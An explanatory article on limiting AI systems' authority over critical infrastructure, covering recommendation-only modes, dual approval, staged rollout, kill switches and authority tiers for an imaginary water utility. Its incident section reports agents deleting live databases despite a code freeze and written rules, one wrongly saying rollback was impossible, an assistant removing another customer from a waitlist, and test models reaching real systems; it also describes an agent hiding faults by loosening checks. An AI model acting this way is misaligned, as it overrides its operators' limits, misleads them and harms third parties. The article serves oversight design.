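# Limiting what AI systems may change in critical infrastructure: recommendation-only modes, dual approval, staged rollout and kill switches

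## What does it mean to limit an AI system's authority over infrastructure?

Critical infrastructure is the systems that supply a society with electricity, water, transport, communications and computing. The organisations that run them have long relied on automatic controls, and some now use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast demand, spot failing equipment and, in a few roles, operate the equipment itself. An AI system's authority covers which changes it can make to this infrastructure, such as starting a pump or rewriting a setting, and whose agreement it needs first. Authority is separate from skill. A system that plans excellent pump schedules may have no means of starting a pump, and even a crude script can shut down a pumping station if it has the right password.

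Operators can limit an AI system's authority over infrastructure in four main ways. They can allow the system only to recommend, require two approvals for a change, try a change on a small part of the network first, or keep a switch that takes away the system's ability to act. Where each method fits depends on how the plant is controlled.

### The layers of control

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. Its basic unit is the control loop, which the US standards institute NIST describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures something physical, such as the water level in a tank. A controller compares the measurement with a target, called the set point, and sends a command to an actuator, such as a valve, breaker, switch or motor. The actuator changes the process, and the loop repeats.

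An imaginary water utility in a medium-sized town has one treatment works, a handful of pumping stations, several tanks on high ground and twelve pressure zones separated by valves. At each pumping station, a small rugged computer called a programmable logic controller (PLC) runs the local control loops. Above the PLCs, a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system collects readings from all the sites, shows them to operators in a control room and sends new set points back. The control centre might poll its field devices every 5 or 60 seconds, two intervals that NIST gives as examples. Above the SCADA system are the office networks, which staff use to buy electricity, plan maintenance and send bills.

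The Purdue Model, the usual way to describe these layers, numbers them from 0 to 5. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, lists established and potential uses of AI at each level. The table below adds the water utility to that scheme.

| Level | What is there | In the water utility | AI uses that CISA gives |
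|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices | Level gauges, chlorine analysers, pump motors, valves | Supplying data to train models and reveal deviations |
| 1 | Local controllers | The PLC at each station | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help hold a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | SCADA and the operators' screens | Models that find early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
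| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | The store of past readings, production planning | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Energy purchasing, work orders, billing | Language models and agents for office workflows; analysis of OT and IT data, including threat detection |

Nearly everything in the right-hand column is reading, predicting or advising. Load balancing and holding a safe state, both at level 1, are the clearest exceptions. The imaginary utility goes further than most of that list because its AI system causes physical changes. It schedules the pumps, sets the valves between zones and adjusts the chemical dose at the treatment works, so it needs a way to send set points to the PLCs.

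The speed of a control system limits where a person can intervene. According to NIST, control loops run continuously, with cycle times from milliseconds to minutes, and people may be unable to meet such timing reliably. A person cannot approve each adjustment of a valve that moves several times a second, but can approve the set point that guides those adjustments or the schedule that supplies the set points. Most limits on AI address these changes. Changes to the control system itself, such as rewriting a PLC's program or moving an alarm threshold, may leave every pump running as before but disable a protection that will be needed later. NIST counts unauthorised changes to alarm thresholds among the incidents that can damage equipment or endanger life.

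Hazardous plants add a safety system beside these layers. The best-known kind, the safety instrumented system, has its own sensors, logic and final control elements. When a measurement crosses a fixed threshold, it brings the process to a safe state, in which the equipment does no harm while nobody is optimising it. NIST places these systems mainly in chemical, refinery and nuclear processes. The imaginary utility has a simpler interlock that stops the chlorine pump if the concentration in the outgoing water rises too high. Designers traditionally kept the safety system physically and logically separate from ordinary control, though some modern products let the two communicate. This separation matters more when an AI system helps control the process. If the AI could also change the interlock's threshold, a single bad decision could raise the chlorine dose and remove the protection against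 it. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards.

### Forecasts, learned controllers and agents

"AI" covers kinds of software that behave very differently from one another in a control room. A predictive model produces a number or a label, such as tomorrow's water demand or the chance that a bearing will fail, which has no effect until a person or another program uses it. Pump scheduling is one example of turning a forecast into action. Ürkmez, Kallesøe and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Robust Predictive Control Method for Pump Scheduling in Water Distribution Networks* that utilities want better schedules because pumping accounts for most of a distribution network's electricity bill. Their method uses a simple linear model of how tank levels rise and fall, together with bounds on how wrong the model and the demand forecast may be. At every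 time step it computes a plan for the hours ahead that should keep the tanks within their limits for any error inside those bounds, and the plan includes rules for correcting the pumping as errors appear. In a simulation of the network in Randers, a Danish town, the method kept to the limits better than two simpler versions of predictive control, at comparable cost. The simulation gives little evidence of how the method would handle a failed sensor or a burst main in the real town.

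A learned controller develops its own rule for choosing actions by trial and error, usually in a simulator. *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a suite of test problems for this kind of learning, includes a residential water network in which the controller decides which pumps to run, aiming to meet as much demand as possible without overflow. The suite compares a learned controller with fixed alternatives, including the network's default rules, which switch pumps according to the level in a tank. A learned controller can be hard to explain, but this one only chooses which pumps to run, so an engineer can list every command it can issue.

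An AI agent, a system that plans and takes actions through software tools, comes with no fixed list of what it can do. Many agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. An agent might receive an instruction in plain English ("cut tonight's pumping cost"), query the database of past readings, write a short program and send commands. Its tools and passwords determine what it can change, and they can give it access to much more than the pumps. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, notes that engineers usually build randomness into language models, so the same input need not produce the same output. An agent that handled a low tank correctly on Monday might respond differently to identical readings on Thursday, so a utility learns less from a single successful test than it would with a fixed program. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded from a workshop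 with infrastructure specialists that prediction and anomaly detection have been in use for years, while generative AI and, more recently, agents are new.

### Four limits in one water utility

Suppose the utility's AI system makes a plan on a warm evening. It would run two extra pumps after midnight, when electricity is cheap, close a valve between two zones to hold the pressure, and raise the chlorine dose by 10% because chlorine decays faster in warm water.

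In recommendation-only mode, an AI system can read data and propose actions, but it has no technical means of carrying them out. Its plan appears on a screen, and a separate executor carries out the actions. The executor is either an operator who types in the new set points or a small fixed program that first checks them against the operating envelope, the range of values and rates of change within which the equipment may run. This limit acts before any change. It depends on the AI system having no access to the controls, so a system that holds a working password for the SCADA system is not in recommendation-only mode, even if it has been instructed not to use the password.

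Dual approval also acts before the change, at an approval gate, where the action waits until somebody accepts or rejects it. The shift operator and a water-quality scientist would both have to accept the higher chlorine dose. One of the two checkers may be a program, provided that it is independent of the AI system that proposed the change. The utility would probably not require two approvals to start a pump, but it might well require them for dosing, where a mistake reaches people's taps. It would then need a procedure for nights when only one qualified person is on duty.

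A canary rollout tests a change while it is being introduced. The utility applies the new pumping schedule in one of its twelve zones, watches pressures and tank levels through a full day of demand, and extends the schedule to further zones only if the measurements stay normal. Otherwise it performs a rollback, a return to the earlier known state. A canary rollout can therefore reveal effects that the person who approved the change did not expect, but the first zone bears the risk of the test for the other eleven.

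The kill switch is the last control, used when the AI system has begun to act and somebody no longer trusts it. It immediately removes the system's ability to act, without needing the system's cooperation, for instance by cutting its network path to the PLCs. It doesn't reverse changes the system has already made, so the valve between the two zones stays closed. The town still needs water, so the utility needs conventional automation or manual operation to fall back on, such as the old rule that starts a pump when the tank is low and stops it when the tank is full. A kill switch is different from an emergency stop, which shuts down the machinery itself and would drain the tanks if used for long enough.

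### Levels and stages of automation

The question of how to divide work between a person and a machine is much older than these systems. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied supervisory control of remotely controlled vehicles and mechanical arms used under the sea. In supervisory control, a computer runs the equipment by itself for short periods while a person monitors it, gives it new orders and takes over when necessary. Their report introduced a ten-level scale of automation that engineers still cite. At the lowest level, the person does everything. A few levels up, the computer suggests an action. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person objects in time. From level 7 the computer acts first and informs the person afterwards, and at level 10 it decides and acts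 entirely on its own.

Recommendation-only mode falls below level 5, and an approval gate is at level 5. Moving from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens when the operator does not respond. If the operator is away checking a leaking pump, a level-5 system waits, while a level-6 system proceeds. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, treat a similar difference as the crucial one for AI in infrastructure. They distinguish a human "on the loop", who can override a system that otherwise runs by itself, from a human "in the loop", whose approval the system needs before it can proceed. They propose on-the-loop oversight for steady operation and in-the-loop approval for high-consequence decisions, such as restoring service after a failure. They argue for this division but do not test it on operators.

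A single scale leaves out a good deal, and Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. At the water utility, SCADA gathers the readings, a model forecasts demand, the scheduler picks the pumps and the PLC starts them. Recommendation-only mode may leave the first three stages almost fully automatic and withhold only the last.

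Giving a human the final decision does not necessarily keep them in charge. If the AI system also selects or summarises the readings the operator sees, an error at that point shapes the operator's choice before any proposal appears. For example, an operator with full formal authority could approve a higher chlorine dose because the system misread an analyser. Independent access to the raw readings would help more here than a second approval based on the same summary.

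Parasuraman and colleagues also argued that automation changes what people do rather than simply removing some of their tasks. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) had already described the kind of job that results, in which operators have great responsibility but very little to do. Whenever a limit relies on a person, as even the kill switch does, that person is in roughly this position.

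The levels and the stages describe who decides and who acts, but not how far a change spreads. In both frameworks, a new schedule for one zone gets the same rating as the same schedule for all twelve. A canary rollout limits how far a change spreads at first, so it can be useful even where the AI system acts without approval.

### When a limit works

An operator can install all four limits and be no safer. A limit works if it reduces harm at a tolerable cost in delay and lost benefit, and a rough calculation shows what one would have to measure. Let $p$ be the share of the AI system's proposed changes that would do harm, $H$ the average harm from such a change, and $c$ the share of harmful changes that the limit stops. On the other side, let $d$ be the cost of delay and labour for each change, $f$ the share of good changes that the limit wrongly blocks, and $b$ the value of a good change.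 The limit pays for itself when

$$p\,c\,H > d + (1-p)\,f\,b.$$

In an invented example, an approval gate covers changes to pump schedules. One change in 1,000 is harmful and costs \$50,000, reviewing a change costs \$10, and reviewers wrongly reject 2% of good changes, which are worth \$100 each. If the reviewers catch 60% of the harmful changes, the gate saves \$30 per change and costs about \$12. If they catch only 10%, it saves \$5 and still costs about \$12. An inspector visiting the control room would see the same screen, button and signed procedure in both cases, and could not tell from these whether the gate saves more than it costs.

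The calculation leaves out three problems. A utility cannot put a sum on illness from badly treated water and weigh it against cheaper electricity, which is one reason to sort actions into authority tiers, each with its own rule on whether the AI may act and who must approve. The catch rate $c$ can also fall with use, because people tend to follow a machine's advice without checking it enough (automation bias). Finally, a limit can itself cause harm, as when an operator cuts off the AI system in the middle of a valve sequence and leaves a zone without pressure.

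Experiments that plant errors among good recommendations can estimate $c$ and $f$ directly. Outage records show which errors got past a limit but seldom how many it stopped, because blocked changes leave little trace. Much of both kinds of evidence comes from older automation, medicine, finance and cloud software. A catch rate measured in a hospital applies to a pumping station only if errors there are about as rare and as visible, and the person checking has about as much time.

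## What has gone wrong when AI agents could change live systems?

Most of the well-documented failures of 2025 and 2026 happened at software companies, where engineers had given AI agents write access, the power to change a system as well as read it. Programmers build and test in development and staging environments, which are separate copies of "production", the live system that customers use. In several of these incidents, an agent that was supposed to work on a copy changed production instead.

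### Replit: a freeze that existed only in writing

Replit sells an agent that builds software from descriptions in plain English. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent about nine days building an application with it. According to SaaStr, the agent could write directly to the live database because development and production shared it. Lemkin had assumed they used separate databases. He had also declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software, and had repeated the order eleven times in capital letters.

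The agent deleted the database anyway, with its records of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies. The deletion took seconds by the agent's own estimate, quoted in Fortune (2025), and nobody interrupted it. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, which nearly led him to give up on the data. The rollback worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already listed database changes among the things a rollback reversed. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, which may explain the false answer.

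The agent's apology is also weak evidence. In it, the agent wrote that it had destroyed "months of work", although Lemkin had been using the tool for nine days. Press reports repeated its statement that it had panicked when database queries came back empty. A language model asked about its past behaviour produces a plausible explanation that may have little to do with what caused the action, so a log of the agent's commands would be more useful.

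Lemkin had no technical barrier between the agent and the live data. His freeze was only text in the agent's instructions, and on 20 July the agent broke it again, seconds after he posted that nobody could enforce a freeze on such tools. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, soon announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode, which amounts to a recommendation-only mode for code. SaaStr doubted that the new mode would enforce a freeze.

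Replit's current documentation describes a firmer rule, under which the agent can read live data through a read-only copy but cannot modify the production database. The agent can still affect production indirectly, because changes it makes to the structure of the development database, such as removing a column, carry over when the owner publishes a new version. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the owner test them on a copy and waits for approval, so the protection then depends on how carefully the owner checks them.

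### Amazon: the same outages, two accounts

The next case did less damage, but the parties disagree about its cause. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let the company's coding agent Kiro change a live system. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* (2026), and a 13-hour interruption followed. The Decoder reported that it affected Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of two AWS regions in mainland China. Employees told the Financial Times that AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers who ran them, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which would have been normal for such a change.

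An AWS spokesperson confirmed the interruption to Reuters, but Amazon called it user error, caused by a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and said it had received no customer inquiries about it. The company told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

Amazon and the employees disagree more about blame than about what happened. In both accounts someone had permissions that were too broad, and Amazon's remedy, mandatory peer review for production access, adds the second check that the employees said was missing. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage with an ordinary tool, but an experienced engineer might not have chosen to delete the environment. The company said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no error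 rates for work done with or without them. Neither side explained what ended the interruption.

A second dispute followed in March 2026, after Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, an internal briefing note listed new uses of generative AI, for which Amazon had not fully established safeguards, among the contributing factors. Roytburg adds that, according to the newspaper, a reference to AI was removed before the meeting. Amazon denied that AI-written code had caused the outages and said the newspaper had since corrected some of its initial claims.

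NDTV, citing Business Insider's reporting on internal documents, gives figures for two of the outages. On 2 March, Amazon's site showed wrong delivery times at checkout, which led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. Amazon's AI assistant, Q, contributed to the incident. On 5 March, when the site was down for nearly six hours, a change that had skipped the formal documentation and approval process led to 6.3 million lost orders.

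| Disputed point | Press reports | Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
| A second AWS outage involving AI | Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon's Q Developer tool had a part in an earlier outage | First, that the incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service; later, that the claim of a second event affecting AWS was "entirely false" |
| AI's part in the shopping-site outages | A "trend of incidents" with AI-assisted changes among the factors, according to the Financial Times | One incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
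| New approval rules | Senior engineers must sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, according to the Financial Times; for 90 days, two people must review changes to about 335 critical systems, according to NDTV | The company introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools |

The disagreement over approval rules may be smaller than it looks. The two-reviewer rule seems to cover all changes to the critical systems, whether or not an AI tool was involved, so Amazon could have introduced it and still truthfully denied having a rule aimed at AI. The Financial Times reported a senior sign-off rule that is harder to reconcile with that denial, and Amazon disputes the report.

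In the one incident that Amazon connects with AI, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. This was probably the outage of 2 March, which lost 120,000 orders. Because the tool changed nothing itself, removing its write access would not have prevented the incident. Amazon also concedes that its systems let the team's error have a broader impact than it should have, so a limit on how far a change could spread had failed too.

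The much larger outage of 5 March has no reported link to an AI tool's advice. AI may have raised the risk indirectly. NDTV reports that AI has led engineers to ship more code, which has caused problems in the ordinary review process. None of the published figures separates that effect from other causes.

### PocketOS: one command, and the backups went too

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database in nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the published details come from the company's founder, Jer Crane, who had an interest in how readers divided the blame between his firm and its suppliers.

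Reports differ on what the agent was supposed to be doing. In Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, it was working in the staging environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It tried to fix the problem with an access token that was intended for a limited function but carried broad permissions at Railway, the company's cloud provider. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) describes a routine optimisation task for which the agent already had access to Railway, and says it misread an instruction to clear up unused resources. The agent went beyond its task in the first account and picked the wrong target in the second, but in both it held a credential that could delete the company's live data.

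A single command then erased a storage volume. Railway's system did not ask for confirmation, and nothing restricted the credential to the staging environment. The backups were on the same volume, so the command erased them too, a common-cause failure. The most recent restore point was months old. Systems were offline for more than 30 hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems*. Rental firms lost recent reservations, and some could not find records for customers who had come to collect a car. PocketOS restored a partial backup but still had significant gaps in its data, according to The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*.

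Written rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands that the user had not requested. Crane concluded that system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives, are "advisory, not enforcing", and the Replit case supports his conclusion.

Nobody stopped either deletion in progress, and nine seconds left a person very little chance to intervene. At the imaginary water utility, a control centre that polled its pumping stations once a minute might not receive a new reading in that time. A kill switch could prevent the agent's next action, but only a narrower credential or a pause before deletion would have helped with the first one.

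### Other reports from 2026

Several later cases look similar, though the public evidence for them is thinner. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a report on a Russian security news site, describes how Claude Opus 5 mistook a working environment for a test one and destroyed a database. Backups saved only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes how an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season. If the reports are accurate, the agents again had more access than they needed, and the backups again did not fully work.

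The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, drew attention to a case in which an AI agent harmed someone who had no dealings with it. A user's AI assistant reserved gym classes further ahead than the booking system allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. The user had not approved this. The directorate advises people to have a human approve and monitor what agents do. That advice protects the agent's owner better than it protects the gym, which cannot rely on every customer to follow it and has to enforce its own booking rules.

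Companies that develop AI have also had containment failures. *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, a TechRadar opinion piece by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, cites Anthropic's disclosure that some of its models reached real systems during security tests. A misconfiguration had left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet. The testers had told the models that the environments were simulated, and evidently believed this themselves. A utility testing an agent on a copy of its control system could make the same mistake, so it should first check that the copy has no working connection to the plant.

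### Why the cases give no failure rate

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, published by Cyera, a company that sells security software for AI, collects 188 cases in which agents did damage without any attacker. Estimating risk from this count would require knowing how many changes agents made in total. The failure rate would be about one in 530 if agents with similar access had made 100,000 changes over the same period, but about one in 5.3 million if they had made a billion. An operator deciding whether to let an agent schedule pumps would reach opposite conclusions from these two rates.

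The count is uncertain too. Lemkin and Crane posted about their losses on social media, and the Kiro incident became public because employees talked to a newspaper. A company that restores its database from a good backup has little reason to announce the mistake. The count also leaves out deletions that a permission check blocked.

Selection also affects the lessons from these incidents. Any agent that deleted a database necessarily had the power to delete it, so these cases alone can't show statistically that broad permissions raise the risk. That would require knowing how common broad permissions are among agents that have caused no trouble.

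Such statistics are unnecessary for some limits because of how they work. An agent with a read-only credential cannot delete anything, however badly it behaves, unless it has another way in. An approval gate offers no such guarantee, and none of these incidents shows what share of harmful changes a gate catches.

### What they say about power, water and transport

None of these incidents cut off electricity, water or a transport service. This is weak reassurance, because AI systems have had few opportunities to cause such a failure. Most of the uses that CISA lists give them no control of equipment, and CSET noted that agents are new to the sector.

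Suppose ten utilities each let an AI system control equipment for a year and none had a serious outage as a result. When an event has not yet happened, a common rule of thumb is to divide three by the amount of experience to get an upper limit on its rate at 95% confidence. Here the limit is 3 ÷ 10, or 0.3 outages per utility per year. This record would therefore still be compatible with a serious outage at each utility every three or four years, which no water company would accept.

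Weak reporting would make an absence of cases even less informative. An operator that must report an outage may not have to say whether an AI system contributed to it. Amazon and the press could not agree on what part AI had played, even with leaked documents and two public rebuttals. If a poor AI forecast led a control-room operator to run the tanks too low, the incident might be logged only as operator error. A run of big failures caused by AI would be difficult to hide, because a large blackout usually brings an investigation, but brief losses of pressure and bad commands that an operator noticed in time could easily stay out of public view.

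Physical plants can have much the same access weaknesses as software companies. A water utility can give an agent too powerful a password or connect a test controller to a live pump. The harm can be harder to undo, since PocketOS could restore at least some of its records but a utility can't recover water that people have already drunk. However, physical systems can also limit the harm, because a tank takes time to drain and the utility's chlorine interlock would stop the dosing pump regardless of the agent's commands.

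## Which actions should an AI system be allowed to take alone?

In the Replit and PocketOS incidents, the access that let an agent do routine work also let it delete live data. Operators can keep these permissions separate by sorting actions into authority tiers before they connect an AI system to anything. The tiers classify actions rather than AI systems, so a scheduler might be allowed to read every gauge in the network but need approval for a rare and dangerous command, however well or badly it performs.

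### Five criteria for sorting actions

DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, ties the limits on an AI system to the possible harm, the uncertainty around the action (treated below as a probability of error), how easily people can reverse the action and how likely they are to notice a failure. Infrastructure operators also need to consider how quickly harm would occur and how many sites would receive the same change.

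The worst credible outcome of an action matters more than the usual one when judging how much harm it could do. An unnecessary pump start normally wastes a little electricity but at worst overflows a tank. A wrong chlorine dose can make people ill. The utility's interlock limits that danger, so changing its threshold is more serious than changing the dose.

Reversing a command does not always reverse its effects. An operator can reopen a valve within a minute, but the change in flow may have stirred up sediment that takes days to clear. *Separating Capability from Permission*, by ExxonMobil engineers Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), similarly counts a coding agent's change to a version-controlled program as reversible, but not an agent's control commands to an industrial chemical process.

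How quickly actions take effect varies just as much. A tank may take hours to empty, while a valve that closes too quickly can send a pressure surge through a main in seconds.

Some errors are also hard to see. Operators can see on their screen that a pump has started at the wrong time, but they won't notice a badly set alarm until it fails to sound. DeBardeleben gives the example of an agent rescuing a failed physics simulation. It could finish the job by loosening a tolerance or dropping a diagnostic check, and either would hide the evidence of a fault. Actions that change what operators can see therefore belong in a high tier, even if they seem minor.

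The number of sites matters because a flaw in a shared change can make them all fail at once. If twelve zones each used a separately designed pumping rule with a 1% chance of a serious flaw, all twelve would almost never fail together. If they all shared one rule, there would be a 1% chance of every zone failing, with no working zone left to supply its neighbours.

The utility should set the tier by the worst of the five ratings. If it averaged them, a change to an alarm threshold could pass as routine, because an engineer can reverse the change in seconds and it does no immediate damage.

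### Tiers for the water utility

For the imaginary water utility, these criteria suggest six tiers.

| Tier | Examples | Reason | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Tank levels, pressures, pump states | No physical effect | AI alone |
| Proposing | Tonight's draft schedule, a maintenance request | No effect until an executor acts | AI alone |
| Routine control | Starting one pump; moving one zone's pressure set point by up to 2% | Small, slow, visible and easy to reverse inside the operating envelope | AI alone, within a daily budget |
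| Network changes | Closing a valve between zones; a new schedule for several zones | Can cut off supply or spread an error | One operator |
| Water quality | Changing the chlorine dose | Reaches people's taps | Shift operator and water-quality scientist |
| Protection | Interlock thresholds, alarm limits, PLC programs, the AI system's own permissions | Can disable a safeguard without any visible sign | Engineers only, through a system the AI cannot reach |

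The AI system's credentials have to match the table, giving it access to the routine controls and nothing above them. If the tiers exist only in an agent's instructions, the agent could violate them, as happened with Lemkin's code freeze.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes permission tiers for agents that run Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many machines. What an agent may do depends on the type of tool (observe, propose, act or destroy) and the environment. An agent may make changes alone in development, must notify people in staging and needs approval in production. Deletion needs approval even in development, and the system blocks it in production. The system also checks the values in a command, so an agent may change the number of running copies of a program but never set it to zero. A utility could check pump commands the same way,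 treating a speed of 80% as routine and a speed of zero as a network change.

Zheng and colleagues assign an allowed autonomy level, from A1 to A5, to a whole application. At A1, the AI works only when a person calls it. At A2, it advises. At A3, it acts under supervision, and each action needs approval, a way to undo it or a way to limit the damage. At A4, it pursues a goal without approval for individual steps, and at A5, it runs operations under policies that people set beforehand. A separate capability score sets the highest level a system could have, and a risk review determines how much of that autonomy to permit.

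ExxonMobil held two AI agents one level below their capability. One repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data and runs at A3 because a bad repair could corrupt other data. The other only advises engineers, helping them use about 20,000 oil-field reports a year, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well. The company's reasons are sensible, but they are not evidence that the lower levels prevented any losses.

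Sharma and Pursiainen add two modes to on-the-loop and in-the-loop oversight. In the first, the AI operates fully automatically, but only on tasks that are routine or too fast for people. In the second, used during crises, people are in command and the AI works only within the goals and safety limits they set.

| Action at the utility | Podala Narasimha | Zheng and colleagues | Sharma and Pursiainen |
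|---|---|---|---|
| Start one pump | Approval, as for any change to a live system | No approval at A3 if operators can reverse it | AI acts under supervision |
| Close a valve between zones | Approval | Approval, or a way to limit the damage | Approval if it affects safety or supply |
| Change the interlock's threshold | Blocked if the utility classes it as destructive | The risk review decides | People set the safety limits |

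The schemes differ most in how they treat the pump. Requiring approval for every live change may be tolerable in cloud operations, where an agent restarts a program now and then, but a water network starts and stops pumps all day. A single level for the whole application is too coarse, because the utility's AI system handles both pumps and chlorine. Sorting by action avoids both problems but requires maintaining a longer list. None of the three works measures whether its scheme reduces harm.

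### Is there time to ask?

An approval gate can work only if people can complete the whole response before the harm occurs:

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{harm}}.$$

If a reservoir holds 2,000 cubic metres of usable water and the town draws 250 cubic metres an hour more than the pumps supply, it will run out in eight hours. The control system might take 5 minutes to confirm that the level is falling and propose starting a pump. If the operator notices the proposal 20 minutes later, thinks for 15 minutes and takes 5 to start the pump, the whole response takes 45 minutes, which leaves time to phone an engineer at home before deciding.

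Electricity grids allow far less time. If a grid that runs at 50 hertz (Hz, cycles per second) suddenly loses 5% of its generation, its frequency initially falls at a rate of $f_0\,\Delta P/(2H)$, where $f_0$ is the normal frequency, $\Delta P$ is the share of power lost, and $H$ is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning generators could supply full power. With $H = 4$ seconds, the rate is 50 × 0.05 ÷ 8, or about 0.31 Hz per second. If nothing responds, the frequency drops by 1 Hz in a little over three seconds, which is too fast for a person to read the alarm and act on it.

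Some actions must happen too quickly for a person to approve them, but that alone doesn't qualify an AI system to take them. Conventional governors and protection relays already respond within seconds under fixed rules. An AI system could instead recommend how much reserve power to keep ready hours ahead, when a person could still review and approve the plan.

The test should use cases where people respond slowly, such as a night when the only operator is out inspecting a pump. It also applies to supervision, with time measured from the AI system's mistake. PocketOS had nine seconds to intervene. A wrongly moved alarm threshold may go unnoticed for months, so a supervisor who can only intervene afterwards offers little protection.

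### What is an approval worth?

When there is time to ask for human approval, requiring it is worthwhile only if it saves more than it costs. Suppose 1% of the AI system's proposals to close a valve between zones are wrong, a wrong closure costs \$200,000, and the approver catches 60% of the wrong proposals. Reviewing each proposal then saves an average of 0.01 × \$200,000 × 0.6, or \$1,200. If review and delay cost \$300 per proposal, the net saving is \$900.

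The 60% catch rate is an assumption, so the table below shows results for lower rates. The calculations use an average value of \$1,500 per closure before errors and leave out good proposals that the approver wrongly rejects.

| Catch rate | Loss avoided per action | Loss remaining | Net value per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | \$1,200 | \$800 | +\$400 |
| 30% | \$600 | \$1,400 | −\$200 |
| 10% | \$200 | \$1,800 | −\$600 |
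| No approval | \$0 | \$2,000 | −\$500 |

At a catch rate of 30%, the approval step still saves more than it costs, but the utility would do better not to let the AI system change these valves at all. At 10%, removing the approver appears to help, but the utility loses money either way. A manager who finds that approvals have become a formality should therefore consider withdrawing the AI system's authority before removing the check.

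Review can also stop being worth its cost as the AI system improves. If only 0.1% of the system's proposals were wrong, the approver who catches 60% of errors would save \$120 per action, less than the review costs. That approver would also see only one wrong proposal in a thousand, which makes it harder to keep reading carefully.

### Small steps that add up

The utility's table lets the AI system lower a zone's pressure set point by 2% without approval. Ten such steps lower it by about 18% (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82). People on upper floors may then lose their water, even though every step was within the rules. The operating envelope therefore needs an absolute minimum pressure as well as a maximum step. A budget should also limit the total change from the last value a person approved. A second budget should cover the whole network, because twelve zones could each start one permitted pump at midnight.

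Podala Narasimha combines budgets of this kind with a circuit breaker that stops the agent and hands control to a person after repeated failed repairs, repeated refusals or a change that does not improve the reading that prompted it. Podala Narasimha considers runaway loops the most likely harm in practice because they need no attacker, but gives no incident counts.

Rare errors accumulate in the same way. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), which examines when software agents may work unattended, calculates that an error rate of 0.5% per action means five expected failures in 1,000 actions and a 99.3% chance of at least one. A utility should decide how many failures it can tolerate per year and divide that by the yearly number of actions to set the acceptable error rate per action. Otherwise, an AI system that acts often will quickly reach the yearly limit.

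### Emergencies

When a water main bursts, waiting for an operator can cost more than acting at once. Suppose an AI system is 90% sure that a main has burst and could isolate it by closing a valve. Waiting 20 minutes for an operator would add \$30,000 of flood damage if the burst is real, and a needless closure would cost \$20,000. The expected cost is \$27,000 for waiting (0.9 × \$30,000) and \$2,000 for acting at once (0.1 × \$20,000), so the system should close the valve. If the valve also supplies a hospital and a needless closure would cost \$1 million, the expected cost of acting rises to \$100,000 and the system should wait.

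These calculations assume that the 90% figure is accurate, which is least safe to assume in an emergency. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that AI systems struggle with events unlike their training data, though they add that stress and information overload also impair people. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) proposes reducing an AI system's authority in abnormal conditions, so that authority lasts only while the evidence behind it still applies. If engineers tested a trading agent in calm markets, a severe disruption could cut its limits or restrict it to recommendations, even though the agent itself hasn't changed. Shajari tested the mechanism only on simulated trading.

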